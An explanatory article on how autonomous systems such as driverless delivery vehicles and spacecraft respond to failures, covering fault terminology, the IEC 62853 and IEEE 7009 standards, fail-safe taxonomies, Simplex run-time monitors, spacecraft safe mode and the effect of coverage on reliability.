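# Automatic failure responses, human intervention and recovery in autonomous systems

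## What responding to a failure involves

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person steering it, such as a driverless taxi, a delivery robot or a spacecraft that manages its own power. Because such systems sometimes fail, their designers build in automatic responses, such as braking to a stop or switching to a spare computer. People can also step in after a failure by restarting the machine, towing it away or sending another. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a 2020 report from TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on the safety of driverless road vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues argue that automatic responses and human intervention have to work together because nobody can presume that the automatic responses are perfect.

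An automatic response depends on someone foreseeing the failure, at least in general terms, before the system goes into use. Bloomfield and colleagues think driverless vehicles make this unusually hard. What people expect of the vehicles is vague and keeps changing. Even the developers cannot see why a machine-learning component (software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules) does what it does. Suppliers update those components, with effects that the vehicle's maker may not know about. Nobody can list in advance all the other vehicles, people and systems that a car will meet on the road. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that failures are inevitable, however good the engineering. Their argument gives good reason to think that some failures will surprise the designers, but without measurements it does not show how often an automatic response would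 handle those failures anyway.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or other cause of trouble. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the system's service goes wrong for whoever receives it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out these definitions after more than two decades of committee work on the vocabulary.

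Suppose a delivery vehicle has a cracked cable on one of its speed sensors. The crack is the fault, and Avižienis and colleagues call it dormant while it has no effect, which may be for months. Then the cable shorts, and the computer stores a speed of zero while the vehicle is moving at 30 kilometres an hour. That wrong value is the error. If the software compares it with a second sensor's reading and discards it, the customer never notices, and many errors end this way. If the software instead acts on the wrong value and the vehicle stops in the middle of a junction, the delivery service has failed.

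Each of the three needs a different remedy. Restarting the computer will probably clear the wrong speed value, but it won't repair the cable, so the vehicle may stop again at the next puddle.

Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system does what its specification requires but the specification was inadequate. Automatic responses have trouble handling these failures because designers usually derive them from the same specification. If the specification doesn't say that the vehicle must not block a fire station, neither the driving software nor the emergency stop is likely to account for fire stations.

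International standards put some of these terms in a different order. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical and electronic technology, defines a failure in its online dictionary, Electropedia, as a loss of the ability to perform as required. This event results in a fault, which Electropedia's *fault* (2015) defines as the inability that remains afterwards. When a bulb burns out, the IEC's engineers would call the burning-out a failure and the dead bulb faulty, whereas a computer scientist would call the broken filament the fault and the dark room the failure. The two usages are closer on the middle term, error, which Electropedia's *error* (2024) defines as a discrepancy between a value or condition and the correct one.

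### Where human intervention begins

In failure response, human intervention means action a person takes once the failure has begun. It is easy to confuse with two other jobs that people do around autonomous systems.

When an autonomous system fails while running by itself, an operator has to find out what happened before choosing what to do, such as rebooting a stranded vehicle. This differs from approval and continuous control. In the delivery service that Bloomfield and colleagues use as their example, an operator approves each transport request before the vehicle sets off, but that decision doesn't help if the vehicle later breaks down. In continuous control, a person steers throughout, at the wheel or over a radio link, and corrects small deviations as they occur.

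People often call all three human oversight, which can hide the fact that one is missing. For example, a company could truthfully advertise that a person approves every journey even if nobody on the night shift knows how to restart a vehicle.

Whether the person counts as part of the system depends on where one draws its boundary. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fault tolerance, which lets a system avoid failure despite its faults, from maintenance, which requires an outside agent. The agent can be a repairer, but they also count test equipment and the remote reloading of software. They add that repair can also be treated as fault tolerance in a larger system that includes the repairers. The operator is therefore an outside agent if the system is only the vehicle, but a component if it is the whole delivery service. In the second case, the designers have to plan for the operator as they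 would for any other component, including how the operator might fail.

### Failure response in IEC 62853

Automatic responses and human intervention are both part of failure response. *Open systems dependability* (IEC 62853, 2018) defines failure response as the activities that start as soon as a person or system predicts or detects a failure. These activities serve to prevent the failure or limit its effects, to analyse its causes and stop it from recurring, and to fulfil accountability.

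Under this definition, the response begins before the failure if there is warning. For example, a vehicle that pulls over because its motor is overheating is already responding. Braking safely to a halt is only the first part of the response, which continues well after the road is clear because finding the cause can take months.

IEC wrote the standard for what it calls open systems, whose boundaries, functions and structure change over time and which different people recognise and describe differently. The term is unrelated to open-source software. A delivery service, for example, relies on a phone network, maps and suppliers' components, all of which other organisations change when they choose. The sender of a parcel, the fleet operator and the car manufacturer would each describe the system differently. IEC concedes that nearly every substantial system is open in some respects and conventional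 in others, and it uses the term only when the open respects matter. That is sensible, but it means engineers have no test to show that a given system is not open.

The people involved never understand the system or its risks completely, so they cannot predict or eliminate every failure. Because they cannot prevent causes that nobody has thought of, IEC advises them to plan from the consequences. This means identifying the key functions, working out what would happen if each one were lost for any reason, and arranging for quick recovery or a backup. For a delivery fleet, it means planning for the parcel and the blocked lane when a vehicle stops, as well as considering what might stop it. For the same reason, IEC wants default responses for faults that nobody recognises, alongside specific responses for foreseen ones.

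The idea grew out of DEOS, a research project on dependable software that the Japan Science and Technology Agency launched in 2006 (*ディペンダブルシステム構築と運用の技術*, 2014). The researchers were concerned that large networked systems, full of old code and bought-in components, had become too complicated for anyone to understand as a whole (DEOS Project, *Background and Objectives of DEOS*). They proposed a life cycle that combines adaptation to change with immediate action on failures (DEOS Project, *Concept of DEOS*). Yoshiki Kinoshita (木下) led the effort to turn this into a standard, which was formally proposed in 2012 and published on 13 June 2018, according to *開放系総合信頼性の標準化* (木下, 武山 and colleagues, 2019).

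Failure response is one of four "process views" in the finished standard. The others concern building consensus, achieving accountability and accommodating change. A process view groups tasks that relate to a single concern and that organisations should be doing anyway. IEC selects these tasks from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a general catalogue of system life-cycle processes. Failure response therefore involves several departments, with tasks for designers, operators and whoever talks to the public.

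For failure response, IEC asks for four outcomes:

- a) The organisation prepares its response. It identifies the key functions and sets goals for protecting them. It then looks for the faults, errors, failures and early signs that could threaten those functions, agrees on how to treat them, and develops the responses.
- b) It performs the response when necessary. The aim is to keep the service going as far as possible, with the least disruption and damage, in whatever way suits the circumstances.
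- c) It accounts for the response. It informs stakeholders and society in general, and tries to sustain their trust in the system.
- d) It uses the experience to improve the system's life cycle.

For 木下 and colleagues, accountability in outcome c) means giving a rational explanation of the cause and paying for the damage, with arrangements for both in place, and accepted by those affected, before anything goes wrong. They warn Japanese readers that it does not mean holding a press conference to apologise. They argue that the whole dependability of an open system rests on this accountability. Any guarantee that the system will behave as required is incomplete and will usually break at some point, so trust has to rest on what the responsible parties have committed to do when it breaks.

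Automatic responses contribute mainly to b), and designers create them as part of a). A vehicle can keep a log that helps with the rest, but even if its automatic responses always worked, people would still have a good deal to do, such as compensating customers and deciding whether to redesign the vehicle.

木下 and colleagues explain that IEC 62853 was deliberately written before there were established techniques for meeting it, to give people a shared framework in which to start the discussion. Committees usually standardise a practice after an industry has tried several versions and learned which ones work. IEC 62853 is therefore better read as a careful list of what a failure response should include than as a record of what has worked.

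One objection critics raised during drafting was that the standard contains no quantitative criteria of the kind that traditional failure and risk analysis provides. 木下 and colleagues reply that for many properties of these systems nobody knows a quantitative method, and that the standard is meant to offer something useful in those cases. They admit that this has not persuaded everyone. The critics seem to have a point, at least about automatic responses, since an organisation could document its preparations thoroughly and still not know whether the emergency stop works nine times in ten or 999 times in a thousand.

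### A delivery vehicle that stops

Bloomfield and colleagues tried the failure response part of the standard on a driverless parcel service. A sender loads a parcel into a vehicle and uses a smartphone to request delivery. The operator accepts the request and instructs the vehicle, which drives to the destination. The recipient gets a message there and takes the parcel out.

When a delivery vehicle stops on the way, it reports the problem to the recipient and the operations department. The operator tries to restart the vehicle's control system. If that does not work, the operator and the maintenance staff arrange a replacement vehicle, and the delivery resumes. If the cause is serious, the operations department asks the developers for a correction, and they fix the fault or, where necessary, change the service specification.

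When a delivery vehicle slows down and halts at the side of the road, its engineers usually consider the automatic response to have worked, but the recipient considers it a failure because the parcel has not come. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that the automotive safety standards of the time covered only the vehicle, and they argue that a service needs more. Someone has to find another way to complete the delivery and recover the stopped vehicle so that it spends less time at risk. Users, managers and maintainers also need to know the vehicle's status, partly to prevent a second accident. Meeting these needs takes human intervention, such as rebooting or sending a replacement, and the request to the developers starts the effort to prevent a recurrence.

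Only three of the original specification's eight main items dealt with problems after a breakdown. One required the operations department to respond adequately according to the situation, but did not define an adequate response. Another relied on the vehicle to report its own failed delivery, which it could not do if the fault had also cut off its communications.

To improve on this, the analysts rewrote the standard's outcomes as requirements for the parcel service. They checked each requirement against the specification, revised one or the other where they did not match, and repeated the process. They kept track with two kinds of diagram. One mapped the service's functions, showing which party owns each function and what it needs from the others. The other was a tree of goals with supporting evidence underneath, coloured to show whether the specification met each goal fully, partly or not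 at all. By the end they had added more than 20 specifications.

Some of the rewriting narrowed what IEC had asked for. The standard calls for mitigating the immediate harms of failures, without restriction. The parcel service's version covers only recovery procedures for users, such as resuming the delivery and paying compensation, which leaves out bystanders such as a cyclist who swerves around the stopped vehicle. The standard also calls for giving society in general an account of the failure response, but the service's version mentions only users, developers and maintainers. Perhaps the analysts meant to cover bystanders under vehicle safety. Even so, the example shows that a general duty can easily become narrower when a service provider restates it in its own terms.

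The trial is only slight evidence that the method is effective, though Bloomfield and colleagues regard it as confirmation. The service was fictional, so no vehicle broke down, no operator had to decide under pressure, and nobody could measure whether the extra specifications shortened a delay or prevented a collision. The analysts also noticed several missing functions while drawing the first map, before they began to apply the standard, so some of the benefit may come just from drawing the service. They made no comparison with another checklist. They also had ties to the standard. Kinoshita, who led its development, contributed to the TIGARS report, and he and Robin Bloomfield had been programme co-chairs of the DEOS Association's *6th Workshop on Open Systems Dependability* (2017).

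Several requirements in the study remained unmet or only partly met. Nobody can judge whether the response is flexible enough, or whether the public keeps its confidence in the service, until a service is running. Getting the necessary information to stakeholders needed the standard's other process views, which the study did not examine in depth.

The most basic gap was in the preparation. The analysts had only brainstormed hazards in a preliminary exercise, and they acknowledge that they would need a more detailed hazard analysis to fully identify the service's key functions, the goals for protecting them and the faults that threaten them. A designer needs all of this information before choosing an automatic response.

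## How automatic responses work

An automatic response has three steps: the system detects that something is wrong, decides what to do and acts.

Suppose a delivery vehicle's forward distance sensor freezes and keeps repeating its last reading, 20 metres to a lorry parked in the lane. As the vehicle drives on, its software still stores a distance of 20 metres. The frozen sensor is the fault, and the incorrect stored distance is the error.

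The software cannot observe the fault directly, so it has to detect the error. Real measurements vary slightly, so a monitoring program can count how many times in a row the sensor sends exactly the same number. This is a better clue than comparing the sensor's readings with the wheel speed. At 10 metres a second, the distance to a parked lorry should shrink by a metre every tenth of a second, but a working sensor would also keep reading about 20 metres behind a car travelling at the same speed.

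The system chooses among responses that its designers prepared. If one of a vehicle's sensors seems to have failed, the vehicle may be able to continue with a second one. But the fault could instead be in the computer that reads both sensors. If the monitor can't rule that out, the second sensor's readings are no more reliable than the first's, and the vehicle should stop.

The vehicle responds by braking, switching on its hazard lights and alerting the operator. The fault that triggered this response may also have disabled the parts needed to carry it out. If the sensor froze because the power supply it shares with the brakes failed, the brakes may not respond either.

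*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for driverless cars, finds that most fail-safe designs make idealised assumptions about fault detection, as if the vehicle always detected a failed part immediately. Real faults are often gradual or ambiguous, such as a sensor slowly drifting out of calibration. The vehicle may then respond late, or switch back and forth between normal driving and the emergency response.

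### Safe states and ways of failing

An automatic response has to leave the system in a safe state. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. This definition allows some risk, and it also covers a vehicle without faults driving in normal traffic. After a failure, the relevant safe state is usually one in which the system can wait for help, such as a car parked off the road.

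Stolte and colleagues classify a system's behaviour under a given combination of faults, f, by assigning it a value, o(f). The value is 1 if the system is safe and still does its job, 0 if it is safe but has stopped doing its job, and −1 if it is not safe. If the system still does its job, they compare its available performance, p_a, with its nominal performance, p_nom, the performance designers expect from a system without faults.

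| Behaviour | Condition | What the vehicle with the frozen sensor does |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | o(f) = 1 and p_a ≥ p_nom | Switches to an equally good second sensor and drives on as before |
| Fail-degraded | o(f) = 1 and p_a < p_nom | Switches to a short-range sensor and continues slowly |
| Fail-safe | o(f) = 0 | Abandons the delivery and parks |
| Fail-unsafe | o(f) = −1 | Drives towards the lorry |

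These labels apply to particular faults, so one vehicle can be fail-operational for a frozen sensor and fail-unsafe for a loss of brake pressure. Stolte and colleagues point out that a label given to the whole system is invalid if the designers did not cover even one combination of faults. Calling a car fail-operational is therefore not very informative unless the manufacturer lists the faults the label covers.

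A part and the whole system can also have different labels. Stolte and colleagues describe an electronic steering system with two motors. When one motor has a fault, a protective mechanism stops it from applying any force. That motor has failed safe, since it no longer steers but does no harm. If the other motor can provide the nominal steering force alone, the whole system is fail-operational. If it is weaker but still adequate for safe driving, the system is fail-degraded.

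Engineers do not use terms such as "fail-operational" and "fail-safe" consistently. Several of the publications that Stolte and colleagues reviewed call a system fail-operational if it keeps working just long enough to reach a safe stop, but Stolte and colleagues define such a system as fail-safe.

Automatic responses in automated driving usually aim for a minimal risk condition. A vehicle's user or software brings it to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot complete a trip. Standards documents differ on whether this is the same as a safe state. Stolte and colleagues think it need not be, because the best condition a damaged vehicle can reach may still be too dangerous. For example, a car that can only stop in its lane just past a blind bend may have reached its minimal risk condition without being in a safe state. In one of their own examples, they have to assume that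 the minimal risk condition is also a safe state, and they leave the proof to further research.

Zheng and colleagues state the requirement for such a manoeuvre mathematically. The vehicle must reach a set of minimal-risk states in a finite number of steps, remain within its safety limits at every step, and then stay in that set. Swerving across a cycle lane to reach the verge could fail this test even if the verge is safe.

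### Specific and default responses

A designer who foresees the frozen sensor can write a specific response to it, such as restarting the sensor while the vehicle continues slowly on the other sensor. Specific responses preserve more of the service because they are based on what has failed and what still works. Zheng and colleagues describe one for a remotely piloted craft that loses its radio link. The craft keeps following the pilot's last commands, and its software changes them only as much as needed to keep the craft inside a permitted area.

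Designers cannot write a separate automatic response for every situation. A system with 20 possible faults has 190 possible pairs of faults and more than a million combinations in all, not counting faults that nobody anticipated. A default response has to cover the situations that have no specific response. It is normally triggered by a symptom rather than a diagnosis. For example, a vehicle might stop whenever it has had no reliable picture of the road for half a second, whatever the reason.

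A vehicle needs both a default response and specific ones, because with only the default it would abandon a delivery over a fault it could easily have worked around, and with only specific responses it might keep driving after a fault it did not recognise.

The default is usually to stop or to shut down some functions because, after an unrecognised fault, the software cannot determine which parts are still reliable and should depend on as few of them as possible. Zheng and colleagues cite Blind Safe Stop, an application for power failures in which a vehicle loses all external positioning. It stops the vehicle using only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors. Driving on to the destination would need far more working equipment.

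*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics: Lessons from the LHC and its Underground Experiments* (2026) describes fail-safe logic at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Hazardous operation there requires a permit, which the logic withdraws when continued protection is no longer certain. Doubt is therefore enough to stop the machine, and nobody has to identify the fault first. Fault tolerance instead uses spare or dissimilar components to keep the protection available after one of them fails.

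Stopping is a good default only if the stopped system is safe. Under NASA's requirement *HR-39*, crewed spacecraft must keep performing, without help from Earth, any function whose loss would be catastrophic. A spacecraft can shut down its experiments, for example, but it must keep the air breathable. NASA also wants designers to consider cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated.

### Time from fault to hazard

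An automatic response is in time if

detection time + reaction time < time from fault to hazard.

When a vehicle is approaching a lorry, the deadline is the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision.

The vehicle travels at v = 10 metres a second (36 kilometres an hour), and its brakes reduce its speed by b = 5 metres a second every second. Its braking distance is v²/(2b), or 10 metres. The lorry was 20 metres away at the last true reading, so the brakes must take hold within the next 10 metres of travel, which take 1.0 second.

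The sensor sends ten readings a second, and the monitor waits for five exact repeats, so detection takes 0.5 seconds. Choosing a response takes 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to engage. The total is 0.8 seconds, and the vehicle stops two metres short of the lorry.

At 12 metres a second, the same response fails because the braking distance rises to 14.4 metres, which leaves 5.6 metres, or 0.47 seconds, before braking must begin. A designer therefore has to do this calculation for the highest speed and the shortest gap at which the vehicle will drive.

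After the deadline, the vehicle is in what Zheng and colleagues call the inevitable failure set, the states from which no available action can prevent the failure. Partly for this reason, they also review planners that prepare before anything has gone wrong. If a nearby car might cut in, such a planner computes one plan for that case and another for the car staying in its lane, then begins with a stretch of driving that suits both. A careful driver similarly slows down before a hidden crossing. This preparation gives the vehicle more time to carry out a response, although the response itself is no faster.

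### Setting the trigger threshold

The monitor waits for five repeats, even though every tenth of a second matters, because a healthy sensor sometimes repeats a reading by chance.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this happens independently with one reading in ten. The probability of five repeats in a row is then one in 100,000. At 36,000 readings an hour, the vehicle would make a needless stop about once every three hours. If the monitor waited for eight repeats, needless stops would fall to about one every 3,000 hours. But detection would take 0.8 seconds and the whole response 1.1 seconds, so the vehicle would hit the lorry at about 11 kilometres an hour. The stricter rule would also miss some faults, such as a sensor that freezes for seven readings at a time.

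Because real faults are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If the sensor freezes once every 10,000 hours, the five-repeat rule causes more than 3,000 needless stops for each justified one, while the eight-repeat rule causes about three.

The designer can ease this trade-off by giving up some performance, such as speed. At 9 metres a second, the vehicle can wait for eight repeats and still stop two metres short of the lorry. A second, independent sensor would also help, since the two are unlikely to repeat readings by chance at the same time. None of this establishes the coverage, which is the probability that the response succeeds once a fault has occurred.

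In *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems*, Bajwa draws on NASA missions to explain how spacecraft engineers monitor for faults. They select quantities to monitor, such as temperature, tank pressure or main power line voltage, and give each at least two bands of limits, by convention yellow for a warning and red for required action. They also set a persistence, which is how long a value must stay beyond its limit before it counts as a violation. Persistence filters out sensor noise and allows time for physical effects to spread through the craft. Bajwa advises choosing "timid or bold" limits according to how much risk the mission can tolerate.

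Even experienced teams can misjudge when an automatic response should trigger. Bajwa reports that sensor noise sent NASA's Kepler space telescope into its protective mode several times. On Cassini, the mission to Saturn, a pressure regulator began to leak badly a month after launch, when the propellant tanks were first pressurised. The engineers had to redesign the threshold algorithms in flight because the originals did not account for this kind of failure.

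### Handing control to a simpler controller

A machine-learned driving system is very hard to verify. The Simplex architecture avoids relying on it for safety by pairing it with a much simpler controller that engineers can check thoroughly. A run-time monitor, a program that watches the system while it operates, determines which controller is in charge. The computer scientist Lui Sha argued for this approach in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

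The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still keep the vehicle safe. At 10 metres a second and five metres from the lorry, the vehicle hasn't hit anything, so it is still in the safe set, the states that break no safety limit. But it can't brake hard enough to stay there. The monitor must therefore use a smaller, recoverable set, made up of the states from which the simple controller can keep the vehicle safe from then on. Mathematicians call such a set control-invariant, because from every state in it at least one available action leads to another state in it.

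Zheng and colleagues write the switching condition as follows:

- if V(x) ≥ δ, use the complex controller;
- otherwise, use the simple one.

Here x is the current state, V(x) measures how far inside the recoverable set it lies, and δ is a buffer greater than zero.

If the simple controller only brakes, a suitable V is the distance to the lorry, minus the distance travelled before the brakes take hold, minus the braking distance. With the invented numbers from before, V = 20 − 2 − 10 = 8 metres. If δ is two metres, the complex controller stays in control until the lorry is 14 metres away.

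The buffer is necessary because the monitor checks only at intervals, and the complex controller could accelerate just after a check. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the controller accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, V would fall by about 1.5 metres before the next check, so a two-metre buffer is enough.

The same safety argument applies at each check. If V is at least δ, nothing the complex controller does before the next check can take the vehicle out of the recoverable set. If V is below δ, the simple controller takes over and stops the vehicle in time. The argument holds however erratically the complex controller behaves, provided that the monitor, the simple controller and the assumptions about the vehicle are correct.

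Zheng and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only as reliable as the model behind it, including those assumptions. On an icy road, the brakes might slow the vehicle at only 1 metre per second squared, and the braking distance would be 50 metres instead of 10. The monitor also needs a true distance. If it reads the frozen sensor, it will keep calculating eight metres of margin until the vehicle reaches the lorry.

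Safe Halt, an emergency system that Stolte and colleagues use as an example, deals with part of this problem by having its own obstacle detection. While the normal driving software is working properly, that software plans an emergency path and the maximum speed at each point. If the software fails, a selector switches to Safe Halt, which follows the planned path and adjusts the speed to avoid any obstacles it detects. Safe Halt can therefore respond to a new obstacle without the failed software, but it still depends on that software having chosen a sensible path.

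Simplicity limits performance. A controller that can only brake must take over earlier than one that can also steer around an obstacle, so it will sometimes intervene unnecessarily. Adding steering would let the controller recover from more situations but make it harder to verify.

Some monitors adjust the complex controller's command instead of replacing it. The filter that Zheng and colleagues describe selects the command closest to the original that keeps the safety margin from shrinking too fast. If the designers allow the margin to fall by at most a fifth per step, an eight-metre margin can shrink to no less than 6.4 metres in one step. The vehicle therefore slows gradually as it nears the limit. Sometimes no acceptable command exists, so advanced designs usually keep a full switch away from the complex controller in reserve.

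A separate monitor lets developers of machine-learned systems concentrate their checking on a small part of the software. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes this as a route to certifying cars, whose safety functions are assigned integrity levels from A to D, with D the most demanding. A complex AI component with a level D function would work alongside a simpler monitor, which could be verified to a lower level such as B, and a verified mechanism for reaching a safe state. In a set of templates for safety arguments, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the monitor's work among three guards, which cover the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour. The division is useful because a vehicle with no faults can still be in an environment its software was not designed for.

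### Spacecraft safe mode

A spacecraft with a fault usually cannot stop, and its controllers may be out of contact for hours. Its default response is safe mode, a fixed configuration in which it does little except keep itself working and wait for its controllers.

Bajwa uses LADEE, a small NASA orbiter that studied the Moon's thin atmosphere and dust, to explain the mechanism. LADEE had few duplicate parts, so its engineers looked for different equipment that could do the same job and relied heavily on fault management. Its software had several preset modes, each specifying which components to turn on or off and which sensors and actuators should control the craft. A single command could switch it between modes. Ground controllers could order some changes, and the craft could make others by itself.

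Safe mode is one of several possible responses. For very unlikely or minor failures, Bajwa considers it acceptable to have no automatic response. Cassini's engineers exempted a burst propellant tank from their rule that no single credible failure should ruin the mission, because large design margins made a burst improbable. For other problems, a craft may simply include the measurement in its routine data or alert its operators. The usual trigger for safe mode is a reading that stays beyond a limit long enough to suggest serious trouble, such as an unexpected rotation or a falling voltage.

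A typical spacecraft entering safe mode turns off its science instruments and other nonessential equipment, but keeps its radio receiver, essential heaters and basic attitude control running. It stops its planned activities, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and sends simple status data at a low rate. Because it still has power, stays warm enough and can receive commands, it can often wait for days while engineers work out what happened. Engineers generally have to send a command to bring it out of safe mode.

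Engineers also have to choose how a craft enters safe mode. Bajwa mentions that it may do so with or without restarting its processor, and that design teams argue over such transitions. A restart can clear an error from the computer's memory, but it briefly leaves the craft without a working computer to control it.

Safe mode is a good default because it works for many faults without a diagnosis, and a spacecraft usually loses little by waiting. But some events cannot be postponed. A spacecraft that shut down its engine during the burn to enter lunar orbit could fly past the Moon. Bajwa therefore wants fault management to let a spacecraft "fail operational" (keep operating despite a fault) during critical events, even if the same fault would trigger safe mode at other times.

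### IEEE 7009-2024

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 7009-2024, a standard on fail-safe design, in July 2024. Its public summary describes the standard as a practical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems (IEEE, 2024). Developers, users and regulators are meant to use it to make these mechanisms robust, transparent and accountable. The summary does not prescribe a particular mechanism, such as a Simplex monitor, or set a limit on response time.

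According to the project's authorisation, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), the standard was needed because systems that keep operating after a malfunction can harm people and the environment, and because developers and operators needed clear technical criteria for ending compromised operations safely and consistently. Under the authorisation, the standard would also include procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. The 2024 summary repeats most of the earlier wording but leaves out this scale. The omission is unfortunate because a buyer comparing two delivery vehicles would find such a scale more useful than an assurance that both have fail-safe mechanisms.

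*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022), written while the standard was still a draft, names three sources of failure: stresses from the operating environment, wear, and the system's inadequate models of its environment. Because of the last, a system can need a fail-safe response even when none of its parts has broken. The paper illustrates the draft with two use cases, one from a highly regulated sector and the other from a lightly regulated one.

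In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace, who chairs the working group, introduces the literature the group collected and describes the standard as a "requirement-based framework". The collection lists 505 sources, including some gathered for a planned extension. Of these, 365 are systematic syntheses of other work and 70 are empirical studies. The search terms ranged from detection and diagnosis to inhibition and recovery, so they covered more than the moment of stopping. But Wallace cautions that the listed sources did not necessarily influence the standard. Readers therefore cannot tell from the list which requirements are supported by evidence that they work.

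In November 2024, IEEE authorised the extension, the *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024). It covers interventions when a system in operation behaves anomalously, and treats them as part of the operator's wider safety management. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still listed the standard as forthcoming in June 2026.

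## Why an automatic response cannot be presumed perfect

Bloomfield and colleagues state that nobody can presume automatic responses perfect, but they do not set the argument out step by step. One can reconstruct it from their report and from older work on software reliability:

1. Designers cannot list every cause of failure in advance.
2. The system will not detect every failure that they did list.
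3. A response is right only under assumptions about its surroundings, and these may be false.
4. Tests cannot show that the remaining errors are rare enough to ignore.

Step 4 is a reply to the objection that failures for the reasons in steps 1 to 3 are too rare to matter. The conclusion is about what people may rely on when they plan. A particular emergency stop might work every time for 20 years, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

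### Causes that nobody listed

A system's design basis is the set of events it must withstand. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish resilience to these events from resilience to events beyond the design basis, which they consider a harder challenge. Some events are left out because designers judged them not credible or chose to ignore them, and others because nobody thought of them. For a delivery vehicle, the design basis would normally include a frozen distance sensor, while a flood that carries the vehicle away might be a known event that the designers left out. The company can reconsider the flood if the climate changes, but it can't do the same for an event nobody has thought of.

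The list also goes out of date as other organisations change things the system depends on. IEC notes that people may even add or remove components while the system is running.

Some failures occur even though no part is broken. The IEC defines an interaction error as one that arises between items that each meet their specification. Suppose a vehicle's positioning unit sends an update every half second, as specified, and the parking software discards any position more than 0.3 seconds old, also as specified. A self-test would find no fault in either, yet the vehicle would keep losing its position while parking.

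Small deviations can also add up. Bloomfield and colleagues mention the claim that significant failures increasingly come from accumulated normal variability. The vehicle that approached a parked lorry at 10 metres a second needed 18 of the 20 metres available to stop, 8 before the brakes took hold and 10 for braking. If it is going 3% too fast, its brakes are 10% weak and its response is 10% slow, it needs 20.9 metres and hits the lorry, although no part has broken. Any one of these deviations alone would still leave about a metre to spare.

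IEC describes these features of open systems but gives no data on how many failures come from unlisted causes. The description also fits some machines better than others. An engineer could probably list nearly everything that can go wrong with the switch that turns off an empty kettle, but could not do the same for a vehicle on a public road.

Computers can lengthen the list. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, argue that engineers find it increasingly difficult to predict failures by hand, and they propose a search in simulation. Their simulator S takes the design choices x, which engineers control, and the outside conditions y, which they don't, and computes what the system does. A cost function J measures how bad the outcome is. The program looks for conditions that give a high value of

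J(S(x, y)) + log p(y),

where p(y) is the assumed likelihood of those conditions. The second term steers the search away from disasters so improbable that they hardly matter. The program collects many failures, adjusts the design to withstand them, and searches again for failures of the new design.

Dawson and Fan report that this method finds a more diverse and representative set of failures than earlier optimisation methods, but it searches only the conditions that the simulator can vary. In one experiment, a swarm of up to ten drones had to stay in radio contact in simulated wind, which was described by 1,280 numbers. Because the search varied only the wind, it could not have found a failure caused by a flat battery, however long it ran.

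### Faults that go undetected

A monitor can miss a foreseen fault because the fault stays below the detection threshold or is in equipment that is not in use. If a vehicle's spare radar fails unnoticed in March and its main radar fails in June, the switch to the spare will fail, even though the designers foresaw both faults. Regular self-tests help, but a loose connector may pass every test in the depot and fail on a bumpy road.

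Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, used different models for permanent, intermittent and transient errors when predicting how well a computer would recover. They also modelled events that interfere with recovery, such as a second fault occurring while the computer is still dealing with the first.

### Responses that do not suit their surroundings

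Suppose that designers program a faulty vehicle to park on the hard shoulder of a main road, and the road authority later opens the shoulder to buses at rush hour. The vehicle could then pull over as intended and stop in front of a bus. The designers could add a check for bus lanes, but the check would need an up-to-date map, and the map could also be wrong. Pulling over is also unsafe if someone is under the vehicle. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian who was under it as it pulled over.

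Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, emphasize that software's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They add that nobody knows how to measure the stress an environment puts on software, so engineers cannot use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

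### The effect of coverage

Engineers express the combined effect of these weaknesses as the coverage c, the probability that the response succeeds once a fault has occurred. The idea goes back to *Reliability Modeling Techniques for Self-Repairing Computer Systems* (1969), in which Bouricius, Carter and Schneider of IBM studied computers that recovered from a fault by switching in a spare module. They showed that coverage strongly affects reliability.

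Consider a vehicle with two steering motors, either of which can steer it alone. Each fails during a journey with probability p, independently of the other. When one fails, the vehicle has to notice and disconnect it before it jams the steering, and this works with probability c. The vehicle loses its steering if

- both motors fail, which has probability p²; or
- exactly one motor fails, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and the response does not work, which has probability 1 − c.

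The probability of losing the steering is therefore

p² + 2(1 − c)p(1 − p).

If p is 0.001, a vehicle with a single motor loses its steering on 1,000 journeys in a million. With two motors, the result depends on the coverage:

| Coverage | Journeys with lost steering, per million |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 3 |
| 99% | 21 |
| 90% | 201 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 0% | 1,999 |

At 50% coverage the second motor brings no benefit, and below that it does harm, because the vehicle has two motors that can jam.

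At 99% coverage, 20 of the 21 losses come from failed responses and only one from the failure of both motors. Motors that fail half as often would reduce the losses to about 10. Adding a third motor would instead increase the losses from 21 to about 30, because the vehicle would have one more part whose failure it must handle. Raising coverage to 99.9% would reduce the losses to 3, so money is better spent on the response than on the motors.

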